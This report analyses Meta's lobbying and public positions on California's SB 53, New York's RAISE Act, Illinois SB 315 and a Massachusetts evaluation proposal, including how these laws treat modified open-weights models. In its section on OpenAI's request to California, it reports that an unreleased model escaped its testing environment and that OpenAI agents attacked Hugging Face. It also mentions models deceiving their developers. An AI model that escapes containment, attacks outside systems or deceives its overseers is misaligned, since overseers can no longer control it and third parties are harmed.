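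Meta's lobbying spending is not clear evidence that it opposed SB 53. Route Fifty (2026) reports that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, far more than in any other year since it began in 2010. According to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*, Meta's spending jumped in the second half of the year, when legislators were amending SB 53. But the Daily Journal connects the jump to a different bill, AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed and which would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots. Meta and Google had both named that bill in their filings. Meta runs social networks used by teenagers, so it had many reasons besides SB 53 to lobby in Sacramento that year.

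Industry Insider is therefore probably wrong to describe Meta as a leading public opponent. Meta may still have worked against parts of the bill privately or through its trade associations.

### The associations that opposed the bill

Meta publishes a list of the associations, coalitions and membership organisations it worked with in 2025. That list includes six of the nine opponents of SB 53 that the Assembly listed in September.

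| Organisation | Position on SB 53 in September 2025 | On Meta's 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| TechNet | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Oppose unless amended | Yes |
| Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | No |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Yes |
| Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Yes |
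| Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | Yes |
| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | No |
| Business Software Alliance | Oppose | No |

The Bay Area Council, which is also on Meta's list, opposed the bill at the July hearing but was not among the registered opponents in September. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, had campaigned against SB 1047 but does not appear among SB 53's opponents.

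Meta calls its list "representative", so the absence of the Chamber of Progress does not prove that Meta had no connection with it. Meta also says that it does not always agree with the organisations it joins, and that membership is not an endorsement. That disclaimer matters here because the members of the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies evidently disagreed about parts of the bill. The groups' July letter has a section on "areas of competing viewpoints in industry", in which they urged legislators not to give some companies an advantage over others.

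The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for the amendments in a joint letter, reproduced in the September analysis, but wanted more. Their first complaint was that the bill singled out large developers when small ones could build equally dangerous models. They accurately quoted both the veto message (in July) and the working group in support, but they used the working group's report selectively, because it also recommended independent assessment. In July, Daylami had told the committee that no one understood the technology better than the developers, and that "a cottage industry for auditing" would not make anyone safer.

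The complaint about size also fits poorly with Meta's argument in 2024 that California should protect startups. If legislators had dropped the revenue threshold, as the associations seemed to want, a startup that trained a frontier model would have had the same duties as Meta.

The groups' complaint about modified models was closer to Sherman's letter. They wrote that the bill would muddle accountability and chill innovation unless it exempted frontier developers from duties over models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. In July they had also objected that a developer could not realistically report incidents involving a system it did not control. These arguments were weaker against SB 53 than against SB 1047, because reporting an incident is a much smaller burden than paying for one, but they show that the industry still held its main objection after the veto.

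Some of the September letter's other claims do not match the text of the bill:

- The letter argued that the bill excluded powerful models from smaller companies. In fact, smaller frontier developers still had to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents.
- It objected to a $1 million fine "for a possible paperwork error". That was the maximum, and the bill tied the amount to the severity of the violation.
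- It called reporting on internal use every three months unnecessary. The bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule.
- It complained that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident. The bill already let developers amend a report later.

TechNet's own testimony in July was milder. Its representative, Robert Boykin, supported the goal of transparency but said detailed disclosures could expose trade secrets or help attackers, and suggested that incident reporting might work better at the national level. CCIA aligned itself with TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce at both hearings. Robert Singleton of the Chamber of Progress said in July that his group loved CalCompute, the bill's public computing cluster, but still opposed the rest of the bill.

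The committee still approved the bill by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September, and the full Assembly passed it the next day by 45 votes to 7.

### Meta's committees for state elections

As the bill neared a vote, Meta was preparing to spend heavily on state politics. In August and September 2025 it launched two political committees, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and the American Technology Excellence Project. Issue One, which tracks technology companies' political spending, reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them. Meta put $20 million into the California committee in 2025, according to Pasadena Now, which says the committee supports candidates who favour AI deregulation. Meta also gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee it funded with Google and the venture capital firm SV Angel. Including lobbying, Meta's political spending in California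 came to about $29.6 million that year.

Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 53 and several other technology bills. ArcaMax reported that Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland did not comment when reporters asked whether the company opposed any of them. Holland said only that states had proposed many poorly crafted bills that would stifle innovation. Meta passed up a chance to say it had no objection to SB 53, shortly before praising the law. But the bills on Newsom's desk also included rules on companion chatbots and warning labels for social media, which affected Meta's main business more directly. The committees are evidence that Meta wanted state legislators who would regulate AI less, but not that it wanted Newsom to veto SB 53.

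## What did Meta do about New York's RAISE Act?

Meta lobbied on the RAISE Act but does not appear to have taken a public position on it. There is no known memorandum of opposition, letter to Governor Hochul or spokesperson's statement from Meta about the bill. Public opposition came from others, including Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), all three of which have ties to Meta. Hochul eventually replaced most of the bill with language from SB 53, the California law that Meta had called a positive step, but the published evidence does not show that Meta asked her to.

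### What the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by both houses in June 2025, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The definition also included models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs to give it similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

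Before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write, follow and publish a safety plan. The plan had to describe protections that, if they worked, "would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", and tests of whether someone could misuse or modify the model dangerously. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

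The bill also banned developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In this respect it was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. If a developer's tests showed that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer would have had to make the model safer or hold it back, not just publish the results. Deployment included publishing a model's weights and using a finished model inside the company.

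Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if nobody had been harmed, and could ask a court for an injunction. The bill gave victims no new right to sue.

Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named Meta as one of the companies the bill would target. But the bill applied only to developers that had finished training a frontier model. By outside estimates Meta had not, so the bill would probably have covered Meta only once it had trained one.

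### Meta's lobbying

The best evidence of Meta's interest in the bill is its lobbying. In December 2025, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. A companion article, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), drew on filings with the state's ethics and lobbying commission. The articles show that Meta paid people to work on such bills, but not whether those people asked for a veto, particular amendments or California's wording.

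Meta may also have commented on drafts. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's two sponsors, told Transformer (*An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*) that he had shown two early versions to the top AI companies it would affect. He said some groups had given substantive responses, but not which ones. He complained that Californian venture capital groups had refused to suggest edits and then spent money to defeat the bill.

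Meta was more open about its dislike of state AI laws in general. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* named Meta, with OpenAI and Google, among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block states from regulating AI. Such a ban might have stopped the RAISE Act too, but a company can want one and still prefer one state bill to another.

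### Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance

National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reported that Tech:NYC, a trade group for New York's technology industry, represents Google and Meta and had strongly urged Hochul to veto the bill. In a milder public statement on 18 June, Tech:NYC (2025) called the RAISE Act and several other bills well-intentioned but predicted that they would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". The statement did not mention a veto.

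Tech:NYC seems to have been more flexible in private. Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...*, cited anonymous sources who said the group had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and the article does not identify the language. The group could still have wanted a veto, since it would care about the wording if it expected the governor to sign something. But Meta's New York trade group may not have wanted everything Hochul later did.

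The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, opposed the bill more openly. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June, it repeated Rob Sherman's 2024 argument that holding developers liable for how others use their models would discourage open releases and so hurt startups (AI Alliance, 2025).

From 23 November the Alliance also ran advertisements under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The figures came from Meta's Ad Library, a public record of advertising on Meta's platforms, so Meta sold the advertising space. That sale is not evidence that Meta supported the message. Meta's membership of the Alliance is better evidence, but Meta shares it with more than 190 organisations, including IBM, Cornell University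 and New York University. It is not known whether Meta paid for the campaign or approved it.

### Did the objections fit the bill?

Legislators amended the bill twice before passing it, so some objections that were accurate in May were wrong by mid-June. The first version published by the New York State Senate dates from 27 March, and the second from early June.

| | 27 March | Early June | As passed |
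|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Contracts that shift a developer's liability under the bill to users | Void | Void | Not mentioned |
| Harm done by another person counted if | The developer made it substantially easier or more likely | The same | The developer was a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm |
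| Maximum penalties | 5 percent of training compute costs, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Limited to models with a link to New York | No | Yes | Yes |

The main objection was again that developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse. A coalition that included CCIA, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress raised it in a letter of 12 May, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). In a letter of 3 June, CCIA (2025) argued that if an engine explodes after a mechanic has modified it, the mechanic would be liable rather than the manufacturer, and that the same should apply to AI.

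This was a reasonable criticism of the two earlier versions. Almost any capable model makes some harmful projects easier, and neither version exempted harm that the developer could not have foreseen. The bill as passed was much narrower. If a group fine-tuned the refusals out of an open-weights model and used it to make a pathogen, the harm would count only if all three conditions in the last column of the table were met. The developer could easily have foreseen that someone would remove the refusals, but it could argue that a mass-casualty attack was too rare to be a "probable consequence" of publishing the weights. SB 1047's final text set a lower standard, requiring only that the release had materially enabled the harm.

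Five days after the bill passed, Hedger (2025) still complained in a letter for NetChoice, *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, that the bill would punish developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors", even though the new conditions excluded those misuses.

The objection was still partly valid for open models. The bill had no equivalent of SB 1047's rule making anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough its responsible developer. Responsibility moved only if the original developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model, which a company does not do when it publishes weights under a licence. The AI Alliance also had a point when it wrote that the bill rested on "untested concepts" of what a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a think tank, told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney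 General interpreted "reasonable". But the Alliance exaggerated when it predicted a "de facto ban" on large open models. The bill would have blocked the release of a model only if it was dangerous enough, and it did not require developers to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

Open-source licences usually release the developer from liability, and CCIA's second objection was that the bill would prohibit such clauses. The early June version voided only clauses that shifted liability for the developer's own violations of the bill, and legislators then removed that provision. CCIA (2025) still told Hochul on 17 June that the bill "would ban standard safeguards that protect responsible, open AI research", and National Law Review repeated the point at the end of the month.

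Claims about startups were weaker. Tech:NYC warned that a group of bills including the RAISE Act would place heavy burdens on startups and on industries such as finance and medicine. But the RAISE Act put no duties on a hospital, a bank or any developer that had spent less than $100 million training frontier models. The AI Alliance's campaign page, *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away*, claimed that the bill would regulate developers that spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model. That was wrong, because $5 million was only the point at which a distilled model counted as a frontier model. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to make 17 of them before the bill applied to it.

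The same page made two more claims that were at best half right:

- It stated that there was no exception for research or internal use. The bill did cover internal use, but its definition of deployment excluded training, developing and evaluating models.
- It described foreign developers as out of scope. The bill exempted small developers wherever they were based, and covered large ones whose models were available in New York.

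The coalition's May letter accurately described the audits and the bill's reach beyond New York, and legislators later changed both. The letter also suggested that the bill might require official approval before release, but no version did.

NetChoice also argued that state laws would form a patchwork and that making companies describe the dangers of their products violates the First Amendment. The patchwork argument became stronger in the autumn, when California enacted SB 53 with definitions different from the RAISE Act's. The First Amendment argument applies at least as well to SB 53, which also makes developers publish their risk assessments, so New York did not address that objection by copying California's law.

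### Hochul's rewrite

In December 2025, with days left to decide, Hochul sent legislators a version of the bill that crossed out the entire text and replaced it with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky reported this, citing two people who had seen the document, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed it. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it." According to MultiState, Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted her changes, but later reached a compromise with Bores that kept several of the original provisions.

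Hochul's official reason, given in her signing memo, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This resembles NetChoice's complaint about vague standards. The replacement is more specific about what developers must write down, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

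There is good evidence that the industry wanted this outcome. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had urged major changes and suggested that the bill follow SB 53 more closely, though it did not name the companies. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations, and named Andreessen Horowitz in particular.

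The campaigns that Gounardes described were larger than the AI Alliance's, and nothing published shows that Meta funded them. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills, according to Transformer. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement attacking Bores, who was then running for Congress, the week Hochul sent her rewrite.

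The evidence that the pressure changed Hochul's mind is weaker. One of Lapowsky's sources had a "gut reaction" that the committee had scared her. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the New York Times, reported that Hochul raised money in San Francisco with the help of Julie Samuels, Tech:NYC's president, and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future. But Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul, and her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions. Hochul had other possible motives. President Trump was about to sign an order against state AI laws, and some people were proposing SB 53 as a model for a national standard, so a law that matched California's may have looked easier to defend.

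Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul on the day she signed, and called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The statement shows that a group representing Meta found the result acceptable, but not who proposed it. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

### What the amendment removed and kept

In March 2026, Hochul signed a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the original article.

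| Subject | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Had to describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Describes how the developer assesses and reduces the risk |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
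| Stolen weights | Reported if the theft showed an increased risk | Reported if the theft led to death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions | Available to the Attorney General | Not mentioned |

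Removing the deployment ban was the most important change for a company that publishes model weights. Under the original bill, New York could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone had downloaded the model. The amended law requires a developer to publish a summary of the risks it found, but then allows the release unless the developer's own safety framework rules it out. The lower penalties matter less to Meta, which could easily have paid the higher ones.

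Lapowsky and the San Francisco Public Press both criticised the new reporting rules for applying only after harm has occurred. This is true of stolen weights, but, as in California, a developer must also report some cases in which a model deceives it, even if nobody has been hurt.

Legislators had already made some of the cuts that people attribute to Hochul. They dropped yearly audits and whistleblower protections before passing the bill in June 2025, but Cooley lists both among the things the amendment removed.

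New York still went further than California in a few respects. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and caps every penalty at $1 million. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, and the office can add reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must pay a share of the office's costs and file a statement with it every two years identifying their major owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

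According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office had opened registration by mid-November 2026, and developers must register by 1 January 2027. The office must publish the names of developers that file, so its list should show whether Meta considers itself covered.

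## Where has Meta stood on the state proposals of 2026?

Meta has taken no known public position on the three main state proposals of 2026 that go beyond disclosure: the yearly audits in Illinois SB 315, the independent evaluations in the Massachusetts Senate's economic development bill, and OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, then disagreed about the Massachusetts evaluations, which Google also opposes. Several trade associations, including three that Meta lists among the groups it worked with in 2025, objected to the Illinois audits.

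### What Illinois requires

Reports give different starting dates for SB 315 because its duties begin at different times. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Daily Herald reports that legislators moved the date back from 2027 while amending the bill. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate on 21 May 2026, sets no deadline for an auditor's first report, so the first reports could appear well into 2028.

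Each year the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act's section on its safety framework, its reports on new models and the truth of its public statements. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result of the audit.

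If a developer's framework promised that outside biologists would test every new model before release, the auditor would look for the contracts and test results and compare their dates with the release dates. If the developer had released one model before the biologists finished, the auditor would describe the deviation, explain the reason for it and recommend how to prevent another. The auditor would not have to decide whether the model was safe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

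A developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, so a critical report could give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit, though receiving one is not itself an offence. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a developer that never hires an auditor.

The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois now requires an audit to check this, though a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Cooley (2026) compares Illinois's audit requirement to the third-party audits in the European Union's Digital Services Act. That act covers Facebook and Instagram, so Meta already has experience with outside audits.

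### Meta's silence in Illinois

Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that would have to comply with the bill. As in California, though, it is unclear whether the law covers Meta yet.

When the Illinois House passed the bill on 27 May, Meta, Google and xAI did not immediately reply to reporters' requests for comment, according to a news story reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. This is weak evidence of Meta's position, since a company may miss a deadline for many reasons. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2026) shows that the House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on 26 May but lists no witnesses. Companies in Illinois can register support or opposition on a witness slip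 without speaking at a hearing, so Meta could have taken a formal position that reporters did not mention.

The Daily Herald reports that legislators amended the proposal to clarify auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets, addressing concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the safety group Secure AI and the emergency management agency. It does not mention Meta.

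OpenAI had a strategic reason to support the bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI sees the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the foundation of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Under this approach, OpenAI would welcome a state law if it resembled the others.

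The opposition came mainly from trade groups. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. TechNet, CCIA and the Consumer Technology Association are all on Meta's 2025 list, but nothing published shows that Meta asked them to object to the audits or that it agreed with their reasons.

### The case against audits

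NetChoice made the most detailed case against SB 315. In its 26 May testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it argued that companies could not meet auditing standards that did not exist, or hire auditors for audits with no defined method. A week later, NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill, or at least strike the audit requirement. CCIA requested a veto on 5 June in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), which also focused on the audits. The Chamber of Progress also wrote against the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

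The argument about standards resembles Sherman's complaint about SB 1047 and, like that complaint, is partly right. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety has no generally accepted standards or practices. The act also does not create a licence for auditors, who need only "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with technical experts. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same developer with very different rigour.

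But an auditor can do much of this work without an agreed test for whether a model is dangerous. Checking that a company ran the tests it promised, on time and with the staff it named, mostly requires access to records and people. The act provides that access and requires the report to include the audit's methodology and a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would be asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. How subjective they are will depend largely on how precisely developers write their frameworks. An auditor can easily check whether a developer kept a promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, but would have to judge what counts as "appropriate safeguards". A developer could also make its audits less subjective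 by promising very little. That is a weakness of the law, but it calls for stricter requirements on frameworks rather than no audits.

In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) made the more practical argument that there were not yet enough qualified auditors. The law leaves almost 18 months between Pritzker's signature and the start of the audit duty, which may be enough for some firms to enter the market. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. That demand could attract more firms, but they would also compete for the same few experts. NetChoice suggested that Illinois first commission a study of whether enough auditors and standards could exist in time. The study would have been a reasonable way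 to test the CTA's claim, but it would also have delayed the audits.

Other parts of NetChoice's testimony did not fit the text that the Senate had passed five days earlier.

| NetChoice's claim on 26 May | The Senate-passed text |
|---|---|
| The bill bans releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" | Contains no such ban |
| Its definition of "child safety risk" is too subjective | Does not contain the term |
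| It does not set out what audits should assess | Defines the audit as a check of compliance with the section on frameworks and disclosure |
| Developers risk fines of up to $3 million for failing to meet an impossible requirement | Limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million |
| Startups would suffer disproportionately | Requires audits only of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |

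The supposed ban on unreasonably risky releases matters most, because NetChoice used it to argue that no auditor could certify compliance. NetChoice asked whether a 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent chance of disaster would be reasonable. That is a fair question about SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, which both prohibited such releases. An Illinois auditor will have to answer it only if a developer puts such a limit in its own framework.

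NetChoice also asked how much human supervision counts as "meaningful". The Illinois act uses the term only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The act does not require a person to review a model's every decision, or an auditor to certify that anyone does.

In its June letter, NetChoice repeated all the claims except those about the ban, child safety and human oversight. It also warned that AI development would move to friendlier states. That threat is no more convincing than it was against SB 1047.

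### Evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts

The objection about standards is stronger in Massachusetts, because outside experts would have to judge the models themselves. An earlier draft of the provision, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, required a large developer to have at least one third party evaluate its frontier models for each category of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report and, in any case, have an evaluation done at least every 120 days, or about three times a year, even if it released nothing new.

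Evaluators might, for example, have to measure how much a model helps novices plan a biological attack and decide whether that help is significant. They could not settle this by comparing the developer's records with its promises. Two competent teams might use different tests and reach different conclusions, and the model might have changed by the next evaluation. But such a review could find a danger that the developer's own framework had overlooked and that an Illinois audit might never examine.

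Anthropic calls the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support it, and that Secure AI Project has written to the legislators negotiating the final bill.

OpenAI wrote to legislators in August to suggest a requirement like the one in Illinois, and warned of "fragmented oversight" across the country. Ryan reports that the company also argues frequent reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. The earlier draft gives this argument only limited support. Its evaluation clause ties deadlines to the calendar and to the developer's risk reports, so it would not by itself make a developer wait for an evaluator before releasing a model. The reviews could still slow releases indirectly, by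 taking up the time of the developer's safety staff or making managers reluctant to release a model during a review.

Google opposes the provision too, but Meta's view is unknown. The Information tagged Meta as a subject of its September article on the dispute, but the tag is not evidence that Meta took a position. The article's published summary says that Anthropic is at odds with "other big tech firms", and PYMNTS's account of the article names only OpenAI and Google as company opponents. Meta could have contacted the negotiators privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

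### OpenAI's request to California

On 22 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, as well as after deployment, and to meet stronger cybersecurity rules (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). In July, an unreleased OpenAI model had left its testing environment. PYMNTS also mentions an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) likewise connects the request to these failures.

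Under such a rule, a developer testing an AI agent's hacking abilities might have to monitor the agent and stop it if it tried to reach computers outside the test. SB 53 leaves such precautions to developers, but OpenAI's proposal would require this one.

This duty would affect Meta in much the same way as its rivals. A developer fully controls a model during training, whether it later publishes the weights or sells access, so Meta could not object that it was being asked to supervise copies run by other people. Meta is not known to have commented on the proposal.

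OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's spokesperson responded to questions about it, and that OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if the request failed. A year earlier, OpenAI had complained to Newsom about the same law.

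Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote in the Guardian that companies "can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. This criticism applies less to Meta, because it has not joined OpenAI in asking for stricter rules.

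### A single federal standard

Meta's preference for one set of national rules is the closest it has come to a general reason for opposing state AI bills. Sherman complained of "regulatory fragmentation" in 2024, and Bloomberg Government reported in 2025 that Meta was among the companies pressing the federal government to block state rules. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws that year, and PYMNTS reports that a later attempt to add a ban to a defence bill also failed. Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's, provided that the federal law requires equivalent audits. But national rules might not be lighter than state ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies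 and let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a law could give Meta uniform rules but also impose the kind of duty it attacked in SB 1047.

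## How do the later laws treat models that others have modified?

The later laws mostly address Meta's central objection from 2024, because none of them makes a developer liable for harm done with a copy that someone else has modified. Legislators did this by dropping SB 1047's duty of care altogether, rather than by writing the exemption for modified models that trade associations had requested. As a result, in most cases neither the original developer nor the person who modified the model has to prevent the harm. The original developer still has to consider modification before it publishes a model's weights, and it probably has to report a disaster afterwards.

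### Who counts as the developer

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to do so. Computing power that someone else used does not count towards this total. If a startup fine-tuned a model that Meta had trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the startup would not become a frontier developer, and Meta would remain one.

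Under SB 53, a company that modifies someone else's model would have duties only if it used more than 10^26 operations of its own, which would cost about $140 million at $2 a chip-hour. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, set the threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations, or about $42 million. Companies that modify others' models are therefore even less likely to have duties under SB 53 than they would have been under SB 1047.

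To decide whether a model is a frontier model, SB 53 adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, even if different companies did the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another company fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish or report anything about it.

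New York's chapter amendment, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definitions as California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's act instead defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. The natural reading is still that the person must have used enough computing power to meet them. But someone could argue that fine-tuning is a kind of training, and that the original run counts towards the fine-tuner's total.

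Under the broader reading, a drug company with $5 billion in revenue that spent $50,000 fine-tuning an open-weights frontier model would become a large frontier developer, and would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A court would probably reject that reading, since the act is plainly about companies that build frontier models. A hobbyist would face less risk, because in all three states the fines for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers.

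SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, after considering input from the open-source community and others. Only the legislature can adopt the updates.

### The exemption that Illinois left out

Illinois came closest to giving open-weights developers an explicit exemption. On 19 May 2026, two days before the state Senate passed SB 315, the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Under the amendment, the company that originally trained a model would not have counted as the frontier developer of a modified or derivative version created by an unaffiliated person. That person would have counted as the new version's developer only if they independently met the definition.

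The text that both houses passed does not contain this exemption, and there is no public explanation of why. There were good reasons to leave it out. Almost no modifier would have met the definition, so the exemption would usually have left a modified model with no responsible developer. The exemption also wasn't limited to duties concerning the modified version, so a company could have argued that it stopped being a frontier developer as soon as someone else altered its model. For a popular open-weights model, that might happen within hours of release.

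Trade associations had asked California for a similar exemption in September 2025. The exemption would mainly have removed duties to disclose risks and report incidents. The request would have been reasonable if SB 53 had instead made developers liable for harm.

### Publishing weights and modifying them

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definition of "deploy", which covers both selling access to a model and publishing its weights for others to modify. The laws exclude sharing a model primarily for development or evaluation, and Illinois also excludes sharing it primarily for research. In Illinois, a company that sent its weights only to university laboratories would probably not be deploying the model, but one that posted them for anyone to download would be.

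The later laws define catastrophic risk as including a foreseeable risk that a developer's deployment of a model will materially contribute to a disaster. Deployment includes offering the model for modification, so a large developer that publishes weights should consider what others could do after removing the safeguards. The developer can choose its own method for assessing this and summarize the results, whereas SB 1047 would have required a detailed testing procedure that covered fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

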